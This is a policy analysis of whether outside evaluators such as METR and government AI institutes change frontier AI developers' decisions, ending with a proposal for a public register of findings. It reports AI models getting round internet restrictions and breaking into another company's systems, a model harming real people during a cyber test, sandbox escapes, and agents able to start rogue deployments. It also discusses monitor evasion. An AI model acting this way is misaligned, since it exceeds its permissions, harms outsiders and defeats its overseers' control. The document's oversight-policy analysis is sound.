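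A documented response may also fail to work. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractor chats until April 2026. Anyone who only checked whether Anthropic had announced a safeguard would have missed this eleven-month gap.

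The Belfer Center study is therefore useful mainly as evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has acted on a warning, which is a serious problem for a government deciding how far to rely on outside testing. It is much weaker evidence that companies ignore most warnings.

### When testing has changed a decision

Developers sometimes change their plans because of a test. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's filters of May 2025 were one example.

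But the companies made these decisions under their own frameworks and relied largely on their own tests. The same is true of the best-known decisions of 2026. In April, Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview after its own assessment. In August, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large gains in cybersecurity and in coding by AI agents, according to X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing the pause.

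An accident also slowed OpenAI down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. METR investigated the models' behaviour only after the break-in.

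In other cases, companies more clearly acted on outsiders' findings. In September 2025, Anthropic credited the British and American government institutes with finding weaknesses in its safeguards, including a jailbreak that led the company to restructure those safeguards. OpenAI said the same month that the American institute, CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. In both cases, the evaluators had a working relationship with the company and reported specific weaknesses that its engineers could repair.

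A problem reported in 2026 was harder to fix. On 4 August, AISI reported the cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made over the previous month. Anthropic attributed the incident to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

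AISI can take only part of the credit, because Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents of its own five days before AISI's report. Anthropic had also described both faults in earlier system cards, so it knew about them before they affected anyone outside the company. Real incidents seem to have given it a stronger reason to act than its own test results did.

Outside scrutiny can also lead a developer to find a problem before the evaluator reports anything. Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The Belfer Center's method would not capture this benefit, because METR had not yet made a finding.

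### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A jailbreak is fairly easy to follow up, because the evaluator can try it again after the repair, but a finding that a company's argument is weak is harder. METR has made several such findings about Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose a certain level of danger.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not cover the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating all of it.

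METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reader told only that METR agreed would not know that Anthropic's argument had little to do with it.

METR also recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers. It then wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticism seems to have improved the report without resolving the main objection.

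### The October review

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

In the argument they reviewed, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining catastrophic harm. If all three claims are well supported, one can turn out to be wrong without making the overall risk high.

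Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A made-up calculation shows why their reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable enough and to get past the safeguards. One reader gives each of these a 10% chance, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Another trusts neither the alignment training nor the safeguards and gives each a 50% chance of failing, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that the model is capable enough. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.25%, so both readers might call it low.

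Now suppose a new model is released, and both readers think there is a 50% chance that it is capable enough. The first reader's estimate rises to 0.5%, and the second's to 12.5%. METR's position is closer to the second reader's, so we can infer little about later models from its agreement about the July ones. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, escaped undetected in AISI's least protected sandbox far more often than earlier models had.

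Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report. Examples in it that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omission made the company look safer, and METR could tell the public only its general impression.

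The review was also fairly light. The reviewers relied only on the internal report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic later gave METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes, including an improvement in the reviewers' methodology, but did not change their conclusions.

It is hard to say what the review changed. METR's deeper access to Anthropic should make future reviews less dependent on what the company writes, but Anthropic had already promised that access in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about three weeks after the review.

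METR found in November that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Whether that finding triggers a response is up to Anthropic, which decides where its thresholds lie and what happens when a model crosses them. Its August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. The update may have improved the threshold, but an evaluator cannot hold a company to a limit that the company can change.

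### What METR gave up for access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such a deployment very hard to stop, but METR expected this to become substantially easier within months.

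The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could withdraw, without the public knowing, until they approved the use of their confidential information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing worrying results. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves.

METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It pushed back only on fairly important redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, which are easier to judge because it disclosed these compromises.

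These compromises probably made the assessment possible, but they make its findings harder to follow up. A company is under less pressure to fix a problem when readers do not know which company has it. The Belfer Center study could track only findings about identifiable models or developers, so its count of unanswered findings would leave out anonymous ones.

### Who can delay a release?

METR can publish a critical report, talk to officials or stop working with a company, but it cannot make the company wait. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic writes that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

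Gyges is right about METR's authority, but METR can still make a difference. The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show METR its records. Another critic, in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, believes that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block or delay a model. The pauses and restrictions of 2026 do not clearly contradict this, because they followed internal tests or an accident.

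Even inside a company, it may be unclear who has to act on a finding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes don't clearly assign authority to make decisions. It also urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitments it had weakened. The board committees promised under the White House Accord may help, but they will still be part of the companies.

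Among public authorities, the European Commission has the clearest power to intervene, so an evaluator could take a serious finding to the Commission and ask it to restrict the model. In the United States, Congress can draw attention to a problem. METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), but a subcommittee hearing cannot restrict a model.

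Even if evaluators had the power to delay a release, many of their findings would still arrive too late. METR published its October review 67 days after Anthropic's risk report and 97 days after the date the report covers. By then, Anthropic had already released its September models.

The other problem is that much of the danger comes before a release. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use. Its August report also covers an internal model that it has no plans to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. An evaluator who could delay only the public launch would not have helped in that case, so the evaluator's power would also have to cover internal use to be useful.

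There is a good case against giving every evaluator a veto. Suppose four evaluators each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, and their mistakes are independent. If any of them could delay a release, they would delay about 19% of safe models. A developer that released a safe model every two months would have roughly one unnecessary delay a year. A week's delay to check the finding might be acceptable, but a six-month delay that kept a model from people who needed it to fix security flaws would be much less so.

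It therefore seems better to let an evaluator's finding automatically trigger a short review and to give a regulator the final decision. The evaluator would have to show its evidence, and the company could not ignore the finding. The regulator would need its own experts to understand both the evaluator's case and the company's before deciding between them.

### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI developers would respond more consistently if there were formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The table gives American examples of such arrangements.

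| Industry | What follows a finding | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Inspectors list their concerns in writing, and the manufacturer is expected to answer within 15 working days | The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug |
| Aviation | The transport department must answer accident investigators' recommendations to it within 90 days | The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft |
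| Nuclear power | The operator must correct the problem, and inspectors can check the repair | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor |
| Banking | The bank must correct the problem, and examiners check before they close the matter | Regulators can issue binding orders |
| Frontier AI | The developer usually decides whether to answer | The developer and, in the EU, the European Commission |

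The aviation system may be the easiest to copy, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has no power to ground an aircraft either. It issues recommendations, rates the replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and publishes the ratings. The transport department may reject a recommendation but must give its reasons.

AI evaluators could do something similar. Each serious finding would get a public number, and the developer would have a fixed time to say whether it accepts the finding and what it has done about it. The evaluator would then repeat the test. Computer security already uses public numbers for software flaws, which let people discuss a repair without explaining how to exploit the flaw. A register like this would solve much of the Belfer Center study's main difficulty, because a company could get credit for a repair while keeping the details secret.

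The register should also accept findings from people who have no contract with the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that policy discussions often overlook these people, although they can respond quickly to new problems and bring expertise the developer lacks.

For open-weight models, a register would have to work faster. A company can add a filter to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. METR has tested released models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A serious finding at that stage can warn users and improve the next model, but it comes too late to prevent the current one from being released.

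Formal follow-up does not guarantee that anyone will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had the power to force changes but were slow to use it. An AI register could fail in the same way unless someone has a duty to step in when a developer misses a deadline.
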